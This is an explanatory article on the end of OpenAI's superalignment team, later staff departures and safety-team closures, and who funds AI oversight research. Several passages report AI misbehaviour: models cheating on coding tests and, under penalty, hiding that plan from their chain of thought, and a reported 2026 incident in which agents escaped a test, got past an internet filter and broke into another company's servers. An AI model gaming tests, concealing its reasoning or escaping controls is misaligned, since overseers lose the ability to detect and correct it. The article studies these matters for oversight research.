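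On 17 November 2023, Sutskever and other board members fired Altman. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, resigned in response, Microsoft moved to hire Altman, and hundreds of employees threatened to quit. Within days, Sutskever signed a petition for Altman's return. According to Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* (2026), he told the court he had expected the company to be destroyed otherwise. Altman got his job back, and Sutskever lost his seat on the board.

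Sutskever never returned to work at OpenAI. Some reports said he was leading the team remotely, but Kahn's sources said he had no access to its work and no part in directing it after late November. The team's weak-to-strong paper, which came out in December, still listed him as an author.

Then researchers began to leave. William Saunders resigned on 15 February 2024 and declined to say why, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Exodus*. In April, OpenAI reportedly dismissed Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, who co-wrote the weak-to-strong paper, over alleged leaks. Hetzner (2024) repeated the allegation about Aschenbrenner in *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues*.

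Aschenbrenner disputed the leak allegation in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June. He said the supposed leak was a brainstorming document about safety and security, which he had shared with three outside researchers for comment. He also said he had annoyed OpenAI's leaders by sending board members a memo about the company's weak security. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal. Izmailov does not seem to have given his side publicly. Without the document, outsiders can't tell how sensitive it was, so the dismissals are weak evidence for any explanation of the breakup.

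A similar dispute arose in October 2026. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* reported that the researchers said their dismissal would make other safety staff afraid to raise concerns.

Sutskever announced his departure on Tuesday 14 May 2024, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4o. Within hours, Leike posted "I resigned". Hetzner dates that post to 14 May and Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* dates it to 15 May, a difference that time zones would explain. On Friday 17 May, Leike wrote that the previous day had been his last.

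In that longer statement, Leike wrote that he had joined OpenAI because he thought it would be the best place in the world for this research. He had disagreed with its leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time", until they reached a breaking point. He wanted OpenAI to put much more effort into preparing for its next generations of models, including their security, monitoring, alignment and effects on society. He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for the previous few months, and that over the past years safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He did not mention Altman or the events of November.

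OpenAI then told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other groups, according to Kahn. But the company told CNN (2024) that it had begun to dissolve the team "in recent weeks", and a spokesperson said that spreading its members across the research groups would help OpenAI meet its superalignment goals. If OpenAI's timing is right, it had started breaking up the team before either leader announced his resignation, so the resignations cannot be the whole reason the team ended.

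John Schulman, another OpenAI cofounder, took over the research on risks from more powerful models, according to a Wired report cited in Gizmodo's *OpenAI reportedly dissolves its existential AI risk team* (2024). He left less than three months later. In August, *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) listed him among eight further departures, along with Kirchner, Burns, Jeffrey Wu, Jonathan Uesato, Steven Bills, Yuri Burda and Todor Markov. Schulman said publicly that a lack of support for alignment research was not his reason for leaving, so the eight departures can't all be counted as protests.

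Goldman's main source was Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit in April. He estimated that about 30 people at OpenAI had worked on the long-term safety of advanced AI and that about 16 remained. His estimate covered more than the superalignment team. He said some of those who stayed had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects.

### Why so few people spoke openly

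OpenAI's exit terms made it expensive for former employees to criticize the company. *OpenAI Exodus* reproduces the contract language and the account of Kelsey Piper, the Vox journalist who broke the story. New employees agreed to sign a "general release" within 60 days of leaving. If they did not sign, OpenAI would cancel their vested units, share-like pay they had already earned. Many people's units were worth more than their salary.

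A general release normally just waives legal claims. OpenAI's also banned former employees from ever criticizing the company, even based on public information, and from revealing that the ban existed. Signing did not fully protect them either, because OpenAI could still exclude them from the events where they could sell their units.

Kokotajlo refused to sign. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI safety teams lost at least seven researchers in recent months*, he gave up equity worth at least 85% of his family's net worth.

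After Vox published the terms in May 2024, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes the post, in which he also said he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed". Vox later reported that his signature was on documents giving the company broad power over employees' equity.

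OpenAI promised to release former employees from the ban, but the forum page *OpenAI Fallout* questioned whether all of them had received the message. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* noted that few people had publicly confirmed their release. According to the forum post *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI*, the company had used the terms since at least 2019, so they were not aimed at the superalignment team.

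The terms make it hard to interpret what people said, or didn't say, when they left. In his farewell post, Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build AI that was "both safe and beneficial". Hetzner took this to suggest that safety was not why Sutskever left. That may be true, but a person with a fortune in OpenAI units had good reason to be polite, whatever he thought. The terms also help explain why Kahn's sources would not give their names.

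The testimony from Musk's lawsuit is more useful because the witnesses were under oath, though they still had conflicting interests. Sutskever runs a competing company, but he also testified that his OpenAI shares were worth roughly $7 billion, so he stood to lose from anything that damaged OpenAI. According to the press report *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*, he testified that the superalignment team had been doing OpenAI's most important work "for the long term".

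### What happened to OpenAI's other safety teams

The four explanations do not all imply the same fate for OpenAI's other safety teams, so later events help to separate them. In October 2024, OpenAI disbanded policy researcher Miles Brundage's team, AGI Readiness, and Brundage resigned. OpenAI defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as systems that can do most economically valuable work.

According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), former employee Rosie Campbell testified in 2026 that she was told at the end of 2024 that both AGI Readiness and the superalignment team would close. OpenAI had already confirmed the end of the superalignment team in May 2024, so her testimony or the report of it seems to combine two events. Members of the teams could look for other jobs at OpenAI, but Campbell saw none that would let her do the work she wanted, and left.

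OpenAI next closed Mission Alignment, a team Altman had announced in September 2024. The team promoted OpenAI's stated aim of making AGI benefit everyone. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that OpenAI moved the team's seven members elsewhere in early 2026. The *Financial Times* then reported that in July 2026 OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness, the team that assessed whether its models could cause catastrophic harm. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) explains that OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

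Fast-growing companies reorganize often, and a team's closure does not prove that its work stopped. People outside the safety teams also left. Fortune (2024) reported that by September 2024 only three of OpenAI's 11 founders remained, one of them on leave. Without a turnover rate for the rest of the company, Kokotajlo's count can't show that safety researchers left unusually fast.

### Commercial priority

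If the superalignment team broke up because OpenAI prioritized its products, the team's difficulties should have begun while ChatGPT was taking off, well before the board fired Altman. Other teams whose work did not help sell products should also have struggled, and safety work that improved the products should have continued.

Most of the evidence fits this explanation. Leike said OpenAI had neglected safety over "the past years", and one of Kahn's sources said the team had been short of compute from the start. Researchers also believed that OpenAI saved its better chips for profitable work, which the company disputes. In May 2024, Fortune (2024) observed that OpenAI's new employees often came from product, sales and marketing, while earlier ones had come from AI research or the safety community. Kokotajlo told Goldman that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence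 over what researchers could publish about the risks of AGI.

The later closures of AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment also fit this explanation, since neither team had an obvious product to improve. Meanwhile, OpenAI kept training its current models to behave as users wanted.

Some commentators went further and argued that OpenAI couldn't afford basic research on distant problems. *OpenAI Exodus* found this implausible, given how easily the company raised capital. OpenAI could afford the team, but money does not immediately buy more chips when they are scarce, and any chips the team used were unavailable for training or running the next product.

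Leike's statement also complicates the commercial explanation. The neglected work he listed included security, monitoring and protection against attacks, which are useful for products already on sale, so even a company that cared only about revenue would have had reasons to pay for it. His complaint was broader than a lack of interest in superhuman systems. He thought OpenAI was moving too fast to prepare properly even for its next few models.

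### Company politics

If the team instead suffered because Sutskever had helped to fire Altman, its treatment should have changed abruptly in November 2023, and safety teams without ties to Sutskever should have been unaffected.

The timing is the best evidence for this. Five of Kahn's sources said that the team's access to compute got worse after November, and that Sutskever had been the only member with enough influence to argue successfully for its share. The source who traced the problems to the beginning disagreed about the cause, but both accounts of the chip shortage can be true. The team may have had too few from the start and found it even harder to get more once Sutskever had gone.

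Part of the decline may have an innocent explanation. In November the team was only four months old and still working out how to use its compute. As its experiments grew, it would have asked for more and been refused more often even if OpenAI's policy had stayed the same. Nobody has published month-by-month figures that would show whether the policy changed.

Company politics explains the breakup of the other teams less well. Altman himself had announced the leader of Mission Alignment, ten months after his return, and OpenAI still broke up that team. Lawfare granted that people could once have read the board's fight with Altman as ordinary corporate politics, but argued that the 2024 resignations made this harder to believe. The board had said it could not trust Altman to be candid about matters relevant to safety, and employees such as Kokotajlo later gave a similar reason for leaving.

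The loss of a powerful leader also does not explain why the team depended on one. OpenAI had publicly promised the compute, and if it meant to keep that promise, the team should not have needed a cofounder to defend it at every quarterly budget meeting. Politics may explain why the shortage worsened when it did, but it could do so much damage only because the company had never settled how it would deliver the compute.

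### Disagreement over method

On 18 May 2024, Altman and Brockman replied to Leike in a joint post that did not mention the compute pledge. They wrote that OpenAI had raised awareness of AGI's risks, released GPT-4 safely and adopted its Preparedness Framework, a procedure for assessing dangerous capabilities. They expected future systems to take actions for their users, which would require "an enormous amount of foundational work". They wanted "a very tight feedback loop, rigorous testing, careful consideration at every step", and said they would accept release delays to meet their safety standard.

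Kahn read the post as a shift from theoretical work on future systems to testing models under development, and Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns* read it similarly. If this was the real disagreement, it may have had nothing to do with November 2023. In that case, OpenAI would have wound down research on distant problems and kept the teams that tested its current models.

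OpenAI's choices roughly matched that description for two years. It set up a safety and security committee in May 2024, and the Preparedness team outlasted AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment. The reported end of Preparedness in July 2026 would count against this explanation, but the report is uncertain because OpenAI denies it.

The reply is weaker evidence of a disagreement than the press coverage suggested. It described scalable oversight, the superalignment team's main subject, as a hard problem that OpenAI had to solve, and promised safety research "targeting different timescales". The team's work was not especially theoretical either, since the team had run the weak-to-strong experiments on GPT-4 and trained CriticGPT on real code. Leike wanted more monitoring and more work on resisting attacks, and the reply described little research that he would have opposed. Kahn's sources complained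 about refused requests for chips, not about arguments over methods.

The Decoder's *OpenAI wipes out its super AI safety team* considered a related possibility, that OpenAI's managers had come to think the danger was overrated and so cut the team's resources. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave a harsher version, in which people who expect a catastrophe encourage each other's extreme beliefs until their employer pushes them aside. But The Decoder pointed out that Schulman, whom OpenAI chose to replace Leike, himself thought AGI might be only a few years away. OpenAI probably wouldn't have chosen him if it had stopped taking the problem seriously.

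### Loss of trust

If researchers left because they no longer trusted OpenAI's leaders, we would expect them to have left one at a time, as each lost patience, and from several teams. We would also expect some of them to have had doubts before November 2023.

Kokotajlo worked on governance, not superalignment, and had considered leaving before the board crisis. After it, three board members focused on AGI safety lost their seats, which "sort of sealed the deal" for him. He described the later resignations as uncoordinated, with people "individually giving up", though he told Goldman he could not speak to everyone's reasons. Another insider told Vox that trust had collapsed "bit by bit, like dominoes falling one by one".

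The distrust extended beyond the safety staff. Murati, the former chief technology officer, testified in 2026 that Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite. She had still wanted him to stay as chief executive because she feared the company would fall apart, Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reported. She also reportedly helped to refuse the team more compute, so an executive could evidently distrust Altman and still put the team's requests behind other work.

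In the 2026 *New Yorker* profile, Altman attributed the departure of so many safety researchers to his "vibes" not matching much of traditional AI-safety work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. Tech Brew reported that he also said OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". His explanation suggests a difference in outlook more than dishonesty. But he gave it two years after the resignations, so it is poor evidence of what he thought in July 2023, when OpenAI promised the team a fifth of its compute.

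When asked about his changing commitments, Altman said that some people want a leader who never changes his mind, but he thought this didn't suit such a fast-moving field. This is a reasonable defence of changing a research plan, but it would not have reassured a team whose plan relied on a four-year promise, particularly if most of the compute was due in the final year.

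## Who has paid for this research since 2024?

AI companies probably pay for most research on supervising superhuman systems, but they don't publish what they spend on it. OpenAI still employs alignment researchers, Google DeepMind has its own programme, and Anthropic hired Leike to continue the work he had started at OpenAI. Grants for outside researchers are tiny compared with what the companies spend on computing. In 2026 OpenAI also accepted real costs for safety, mainly to monitor and contain its existing models.

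### OpenAI's alignment research after the breakup

OpenAI spread the superalignment team's members across its research groups in May 2024. Schulman then took over the alignment work but left for Anthropic that August. By February 2025 he had moved to a start-up founded by Murati, as Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported. Lilian Weng, formerly OpenAI's safety lead, joined the same start-up.

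The Preparedness team changed leaders nearly as often. OpenAI moved its first head, Aleksander Mądry, to work on AI reasoning in July 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down in 2025, and a spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams now shared the work. The 2026 dispute over whether the team still exists is harder to judge because OpenAI had already divided up its work the year before. The company still had a head of Preparedness in July 2026, according to Chen (2026), in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*.

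That reorganization began when Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, left. Stan's *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (2026) reported that OpenAI merged safety with research under a new vice president. Mia Glaese, previously the head of alignment, got the job, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). The merger could help oversight research by giving someone from alignment a say over how the company builds its models. The superalignment team had no such say after Sutskever left. The merger could also hurt oversight research, because the safety teams now answer to someone also responsible for research progress.

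None of these changes shows how much OpenAI spends on oversight, which was not the main job of Preparedness, AGI Readiness or Mission Alignment. In *Hello World*, the post introducing a blog for its alignment researchers, OpenAI said it had dedicated alignment and safety teams but called the research "the shared work of many teams". Spreading the work may be sensible, but it means outsiders have no single team whose staff or chips they could count.

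OpenAI's published research gives a better idea of what it has been paying for. Much of it concerns reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o read the chain of thought of a more capable model as it worked on programming tasks. The more capable model sometimes cheated, for example by making a test pass without writing the code the test was meant to check, and its chain of thought often included the plan to do so. GPT-4o caught far more cheating when it could read the chain of thought than when it saw only the model's actions.

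As in the 2023 experiments, a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but this time the weaker model monitored the stronger one while it worked.

The method has a serious weakness, which the same researchers found by penalizing the strong model whenever the monitor objected to its reasoning. At first the model cheated less. With more training it went back to cheating but stopped mentioning it in its chain of thought. The researchers advised developers not to penalize models for their reasoning in this way, even if that means tolerating reasoning that looks bad. The researchers who worked on prover–verifier games had given a similar warning in 2024.

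OpenAI's researchers then tried to measure monitorability, meaning how well people or other models can tell from a model's reasoning and actions what it is doing. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that most leading models were fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable. Giving a weak monitor more computing time to think made it better at watching a strong model, and the improvement was greater if the monitor could read the strong model's chain of thought. The researchers also found that a developer could sometimes replace a large model with a smaller one that reasoned for longer and was about as capable and easier to monitor, but cost more to run.

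A company can calculate this extra cost of oversight, which is rare in this field. But the monitors in these studies only had to recognize ordinary misbehaviour, such as cheating on a test, when they read about it in a model's reasoning. A superhuman system might write down a harmful plan that no monitor understands. The research helps with stronger models as long as their reasoning stays honest and people or weaker models can follow it.

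Other recent work at OpenAI is about present systems. The front page of its alignment blog describes LASER, a method for choosing the most useful data for safety evaluations. It combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to make the evaluations more efficient.

In October 2026, OpenAI called monitorability "a core piece of our research program" and said it continued to invest "significant resources" in it. OpenAI gave no figure in the statement, which Financial Express reproduced in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company was also defending its decision to dismiss Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who had urged OpenAI in an open letter to preserve its ability to monitor advanced models.

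Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said OpenAI told him it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, although talking to METR was his job. OpenAI said the three researchers had broken its rules on sensitive information and that it didn't fire them for raising safety concerns. Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the internal investigation. OpenAI still lost people who worked on the subject it called central.

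### What OpenAI gave up in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Under pressure to prevent another such incident, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, "at a real competitive cost". The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI did so because an agent had got past a filter on its internet access during training and sent questions to an outside chatbot.

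OpenAI has not said how much the pause cost. As a rough guide, Epoch AI estimated that the company spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, including some $5 billion on research and training, or nearly $100 million a week. If a pause left a tenth of the research and training chips idle for one week, it would waste about $10 million. OpenAI's capacity has grown a great deal since 2024, so leaving the same fraction idle would now cost more. But a company can use the chips for other work during a pause, and the time its competitors gained may have mattered more than the money.

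OpenAI had a reason to emphasize what it gave up by pausing, because it was asking its competitors to accept common standards. Even so, the pause is good evidence that a safety problem can interrupt OpenAI's most valuable work. The decision was easier than the one Leike worried about in 2023, because an agent had already got around OpenAI's controls, so the company did not have to rely on the doubts of a few experts.

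Altman said the same month that OpenAI now writes a safety case before each large reinforcement-learning run that it expects to make a model much more capable. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the company can go ahead safely. According to The Free Press Journal, Altman said older safety frameworks had focused more on releasing finished models than on what happens during development. He acknowledged that safety cases and monitoring would slow OpenAI down but called them "well worth this cost".

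Safety cases give oversight research a direct use, because a developer that has to argue that its monitors would catch a misbehaving model needs experiments showing that they do. But a company that writes and approves its own safety cases can decide how much evidence is enough. Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, wrote in OpenAI's *An Alien Mind* that the company would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", but he did not think action by one company would be sufficient.

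On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed that the whole industry adopt limits, which would change over time, on how far AI systems may exceed people's abilities. It also proposed a series of capability thresholds that developers could pass only by showing adequate safeguards. To pass the first threshold, a developer would mainly have to show that its models could still be monitored.

For measuring capability, OpenAI favoured perplexity, used alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text:

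perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of words or word fragments in the text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the one at position i. A model that always gave the correct word or fragment a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, the same as if it were guessing at random among four options. A better model has a lower perplexity.

Measuring perplexity requires no exam questions, which soon become too easy for models. To make comparisons easier, OpenAI also published its own models' perplexity over time, although it regarded the data as competitively sensitive. But companies can compare perplexities fairly only if they use the same text and allow for differences in how their models divide it into fragments. Reinforcement learning can also make a model much better at difficult tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a threshold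 based on perplexity alone could miss some of the most important progress.

OpenAI justified the focus on monitorability by saying that models had become harder to monitor as they grew more capable. A year earlier, Guan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning had not noticeably reduced monitorability in the models they tested. Either newer models are different or the earlier tests missed something, and either would be a reason to fund more of this research.

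If governments or companies adopted such thresholds, a developer that could not monitor its models would be unable to build more capable ones. Developers would then need oversight to make money from their next models. In November 2026 this was only a proposal, and it did not specify how good the monitoring had to be.

### The outside assessors

OpenAI's other visible expense in late 2026 was opening its offices to outside researchers. On 12 September, after Anthropic made a similar promise, Altman pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ten days later, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for their work, including time for the company to fix problems before assessors made them public.

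In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, on 16 November, the company named four organisations. Mowshowitz reproduced much of what they agreed to do:

- Apollo Research would place six people at OpenAI for four months. They would examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR would look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests had missed.
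- Transluce would spend six weeks reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to check a model's alignment after training.
- Goodfire would study models' internals during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

Apollo's assignment is the closest to the superalignment plan. Apollo will test the claims that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any such attempt. In 2023 OpenAI planned to do this kind of validation with its own team, but outsiders will now do some of it, on existing models.

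Not all of the agreements involve paying the assessors. Transluce, a nonprofit, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it will take no money from OpenAI for the six-week pilot, though the company will cover computing, equipment and office space. Refusing payment protects Transluce's independence, but someone other than OpenAI then has to pay the researchers' salaries.

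Critics objected mainly to the limits on access. OpenAI must approve the Transluce researchers who take part, and it decides on any request for more access. It can ask Transluce to remove confidential material from the report, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce says the access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce can, however, report which requests OpenAI refused, and the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive an uncut version of the report.

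Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argued that an independent investigation would not let OpenAI decide so much of what assessors can see. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the article's complaint about access matches the published terms. METR had said in October that assessors should ideally have roughly the same access to code and systems as an employee studying the same questions, and OpenAI acknowledged that the agreed work was narrower than METR had proposed.

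In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to staff. Interviews matter because employees can tell an assessor where to look. Apollo may speak to approved employees, but it can publish what they say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

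OpenAI replied that nobody had yet set standards for assessments like these and that it expected to deepen the arrangements over time. That is plausible for a first attempt, and Transluce already expects broader access in early 2027. But Altman had promised the kind of access an employee has, and OpenAI has not provided it. Mowshowitz also noticed that none of the four would check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. This omission is significant because OpenAI never accounted for its 20% pledge.

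The agreements are also weak evidence of what customers will pay for. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI linked them to its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that it and five other companies signed in September. California sued OpenAI in the same week, accusing it of putting growth and rapid development ahead of safety. Some of the demand for this work therefore came from governments.

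### Anthropic, Safe Superintelligence and Google DeepMind

On 28 May 2024, less than two weeks after leaving OpenAI, Leike announced that he was joining Anthropic "to continue the superalignment mission". His new team would study scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization and automated alignment research, which covered most of the agenda he had led at OpenAI.

Anthropic had paid for this kind of research before he arrived. In its 2022 study, *Measuring progress on scalable oversight for large language models*, people answered difficult questions with help from an unreliable chatbot. They did better than either the chatbot or people working alone, and the researchers took this as a sign that the models of that time could be used to study scalable oversight.

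At least one commercial laboratory, OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, has funded research aimed directly at superhuman systems. Anthropic may not be typical, since former OpenAI safety staff founded it and its reputation depends partly on safety. It has published little about what it pays the researchers doing this work or how many chips it gives them.

Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024. The company said it would have one goal and one product, a safe superintelligence, and would protect its work from short-term commercial pressure. In September, Reuters reported that investors had put in $1 billion. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that the company had raised another $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion.

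These investors backed a company with no product to sell because they wanted a share in a future superintelligence. Nobody outside the company knows how much of their $3 billion goes towards supervising such a system, so it would be wrong to count all of it as alignment funding, or none of it. Safe Superintelligence does not appear to have published oversight research that others could use.

Google DeepMind has published more. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) compared several ways for a weak model to judge a strong model's answers. On every kind of task, the judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, in which one strong model argued for a single answer that might be wrong.

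Debate compared less favourably with judges who answered the questions alone. It helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see, but the results were mixed on other tasks. This fits the later finding that debate is most useful to a judge who would otherwise struggle.

DeepMind also made oversight part of a wider plan in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah and colleagues, 2025). It would use AI assistance to help people judge a system's work during training, then monitor and restrict the system in case training has failed. Google has not said how much it spends on either part.

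### The Alignment Project and the published sums

Public money comes mainly through the Alignment Project, a research fund created by the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that studies risks from advanced AI. In February 2026 OpenAI gave the fund $7.5 million, bringing its total to more than £27 million. According to Business Today, individual projects usually receive between £50,000 and £1 million, and some also get computing resources.

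Its subjects include economics, game theory, cryptography and computational complexity. OpenAI said it wanted to fund work that would still be valuable if the leading methods stopped working on more advanced systems. It had set up the superalignment team for a similar reason. Unlike the Fast Grants programme, the donation gave OpenAI no part in choosing the projects. By then OpenAI had lost much of the expertise behind its own grants. Only three of the ten main contributors to the Fast Grants announcement still worked there in May 2024, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*.

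The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has far more money to give away. In early 2026 it pledged $1 billion in grants over a year. WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* lists health and life-science research, along with efforts to reduce AI's harm to jobs, the economy and mental health. The foundation also put Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI cofounder, in charge of "AI resilience", meaning work on the new challenges that more capable AI will bring. That work could include alignment, but the announcement named no amount for it, so this section doesn't yet count any of the $1 billion.

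| Date | Payer | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| From May 2024 | Anthropic | Unknown | Leike's team, on supervising superhuman systems |
| September 2024 | Investors in Safe Superintelligence | $1 billion | Building a safe superintelligence; share for oversight unknown |
| April 2025 | Investors in Safe Superintelligence | $2 billion | Same |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | $7.5 million | Independent research through the Alignment Project |
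| February 2026 | All Alignment Project funders, including OpenAI | More than £27 million (about $34 million) | Independent alignment research |
| Early 2026 | OpenAI Foundation | $1 billion over a year | Health research and AI's effects on society; no sum named for alignment |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Unknown | Pause to improve the safety and security of present models |
| November 2026 | OpenAI | Unknown | Computing and facilities for outside checks on present models |

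OpenAI spent $7.5 million on compute about every nine hours in 2024, based on Epoch AI's estimate. The entire Alignment Project fund would have covered less than two days of that spending. OpenAI's spending on compute has risen since, so its donation would now cover even less time.

The money also goes to two kinds of work. Through its pause and its agreements with assessors, OpenAI funds checks on present models, whose misbehaviour people can still recognize when they find it. Leike's team at Anthropic and DeepMind's debate research focus on supervising AI work that people could not judge alone. Research on monitorability falls between the two, and the Alignment Project can support both. Spending specifically on supervision beyond human ability is therefore either hidden inside company budgets or combined with spending on other alignment work.

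Those hidden budgets could easily be larger than the public grants. Suppose a company employed 25 oversight researchers, about as many as the superalignment team had when it closed, and each cost $1 million a year in pay and overheads. Excluding computing costs, the company would spend $25 million a year, nearly three-quarters of the total the Alignment Project has raised.

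## How much can one team's end show about commercial demand?

Because AI companies don't publish what they spend on oversight, people who argue about commercial demand mostly reason from incentives. Optimists expect companies to pay for alignment because customers won't buy models that misbehave. Pessimists point to the end of the superalignment team. This supports their view only weakly, because even a company that valued the research might have broken up the team after its leader helped to fire the chief executive.

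### The case that alignment sells

A chatbot that ignores instructions or insults its users sells badly, so its developer can make money by fixing it. The usual example is RLHF, which researchers developed as an alignment method and OpenAI then used to help build ChatGPT.

Anthropic's executives say their sales support the argument. In *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, Kahn (2025) reported that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had found "synergies" between its safety work and what businesses wanted to buy. Kate Jensen, who runs Anthropic's business in the Americas, said customers wanted to know, "Does the model do what you asked it to do?" She thought this shouldn't set one company apart, but for now it did. A Salesforce manager said customers in finance and health care had pushed his company to work more closely with Anthropic because they considered its model, Claude, more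 secure.

These customers wanted current models to be reliable, and according to Kahn, Claude succeeded largely because it was better than its rivals at tasks such as coding. A reputation for safety can also become a burden. Fortune (2026) suggested that Amodei's constant talk of AI's dangers might be part of Anthropic's problem.

The strongest version of the optimistic argument also covers superhuman systems. Aschenbrenner, who later co-wrote the weak-to-strong paper, made it in *Want to win the AGI race* (Aschenbrenner, 2023). He questioned whether a company could deploy a far more capable model across the economy if it could not ensure that the model obeyed the law. He expected the public, governments and the company's own employees to demand assurance first, much as regulators do before they approve a drug. He argued that RLHF could not provide it, because people would no longer be able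 to judge the model's work. The company might then be unable to release a very valuable system.

On this view, oversight research is valuable even if nobody is sure it will be needed. Suppose a release would earn $100 billion, and there is a 50% chance that doubts about safety would block it. A method that removed those doubts would be worth $50 billion on average. Aschenbrenner thought companies were investing far too little, and meant the argument partly as a warning to them.

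A commenter, Akash, replied that commercial incentives lead companies to make a system appear to do what users want, which is different from making sure that it does. Customers are in much the same position as the raters in RLHF. If they can't tell sound work from work that only looks sound, they have no reason to pay more for the sound version, and they may even prefer the worse one. *Sam Altman May Control Our Future* (Farrow and Marantz, 2026), a *New Yorker* article, notes that models learn to flatter people because people tend to like agreeable answers, and that the major laboratories sometimes tolerate such problems.

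Another commenter defended Aschenbrenner by pointing out that he expected governments and the public, rather than customers, to demand better tests than an ordinary buyer could carry out. This is fair, but it makes the argument depend on politics. A company that funds oversight because a regulator would otherwise block its product is responding to a commercial incentive that the regulator created.

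### Who paid for RLHF before it made money?

RLHF is a less helpful precedent than it first appears, because the people who developed it were not trying to improve a product. Paul Christiano, who worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, recalls in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023) that most of the machine-learning researchers he had talked to before 2017 thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. He wanted to show that it could work so that researchers could move on to harder problems, including supervision with the help of AI. When he left at the start of 2021, Leike took over his team.

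In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out, Christiano wrote that RLHF was still not very important to companies' profits. He thought developers could do nearly as well by training models to imitate good examples. He expected RLHF to matter more over time, but by then companies would adopt it anyway.

Habryka, who runs LessWrong, found this baffling. He argued that RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT's success had done as much for AI development as roughly $10 billion of investment. Christiano gave more credit to the free chat window, which let ordinary people discover how good language models had become. He also pointed out that ChatGPT's underlying model was considerably better than GPT-3.

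Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, behaved so badly that it made the front page of *The New York Times*. Habryka called it "economically unviable" and took this as evidence that RLHF had been commercially decisive, relying on another commenter's guess that Microsoft had trained Sydney without it. Christiano thought Microsoft had simply trained Sydney poorly. Sydney often repeated itself, which older models trained without RLHF did not do. Comparing two products that differed in so many ways could not show how much a single training method was worth.

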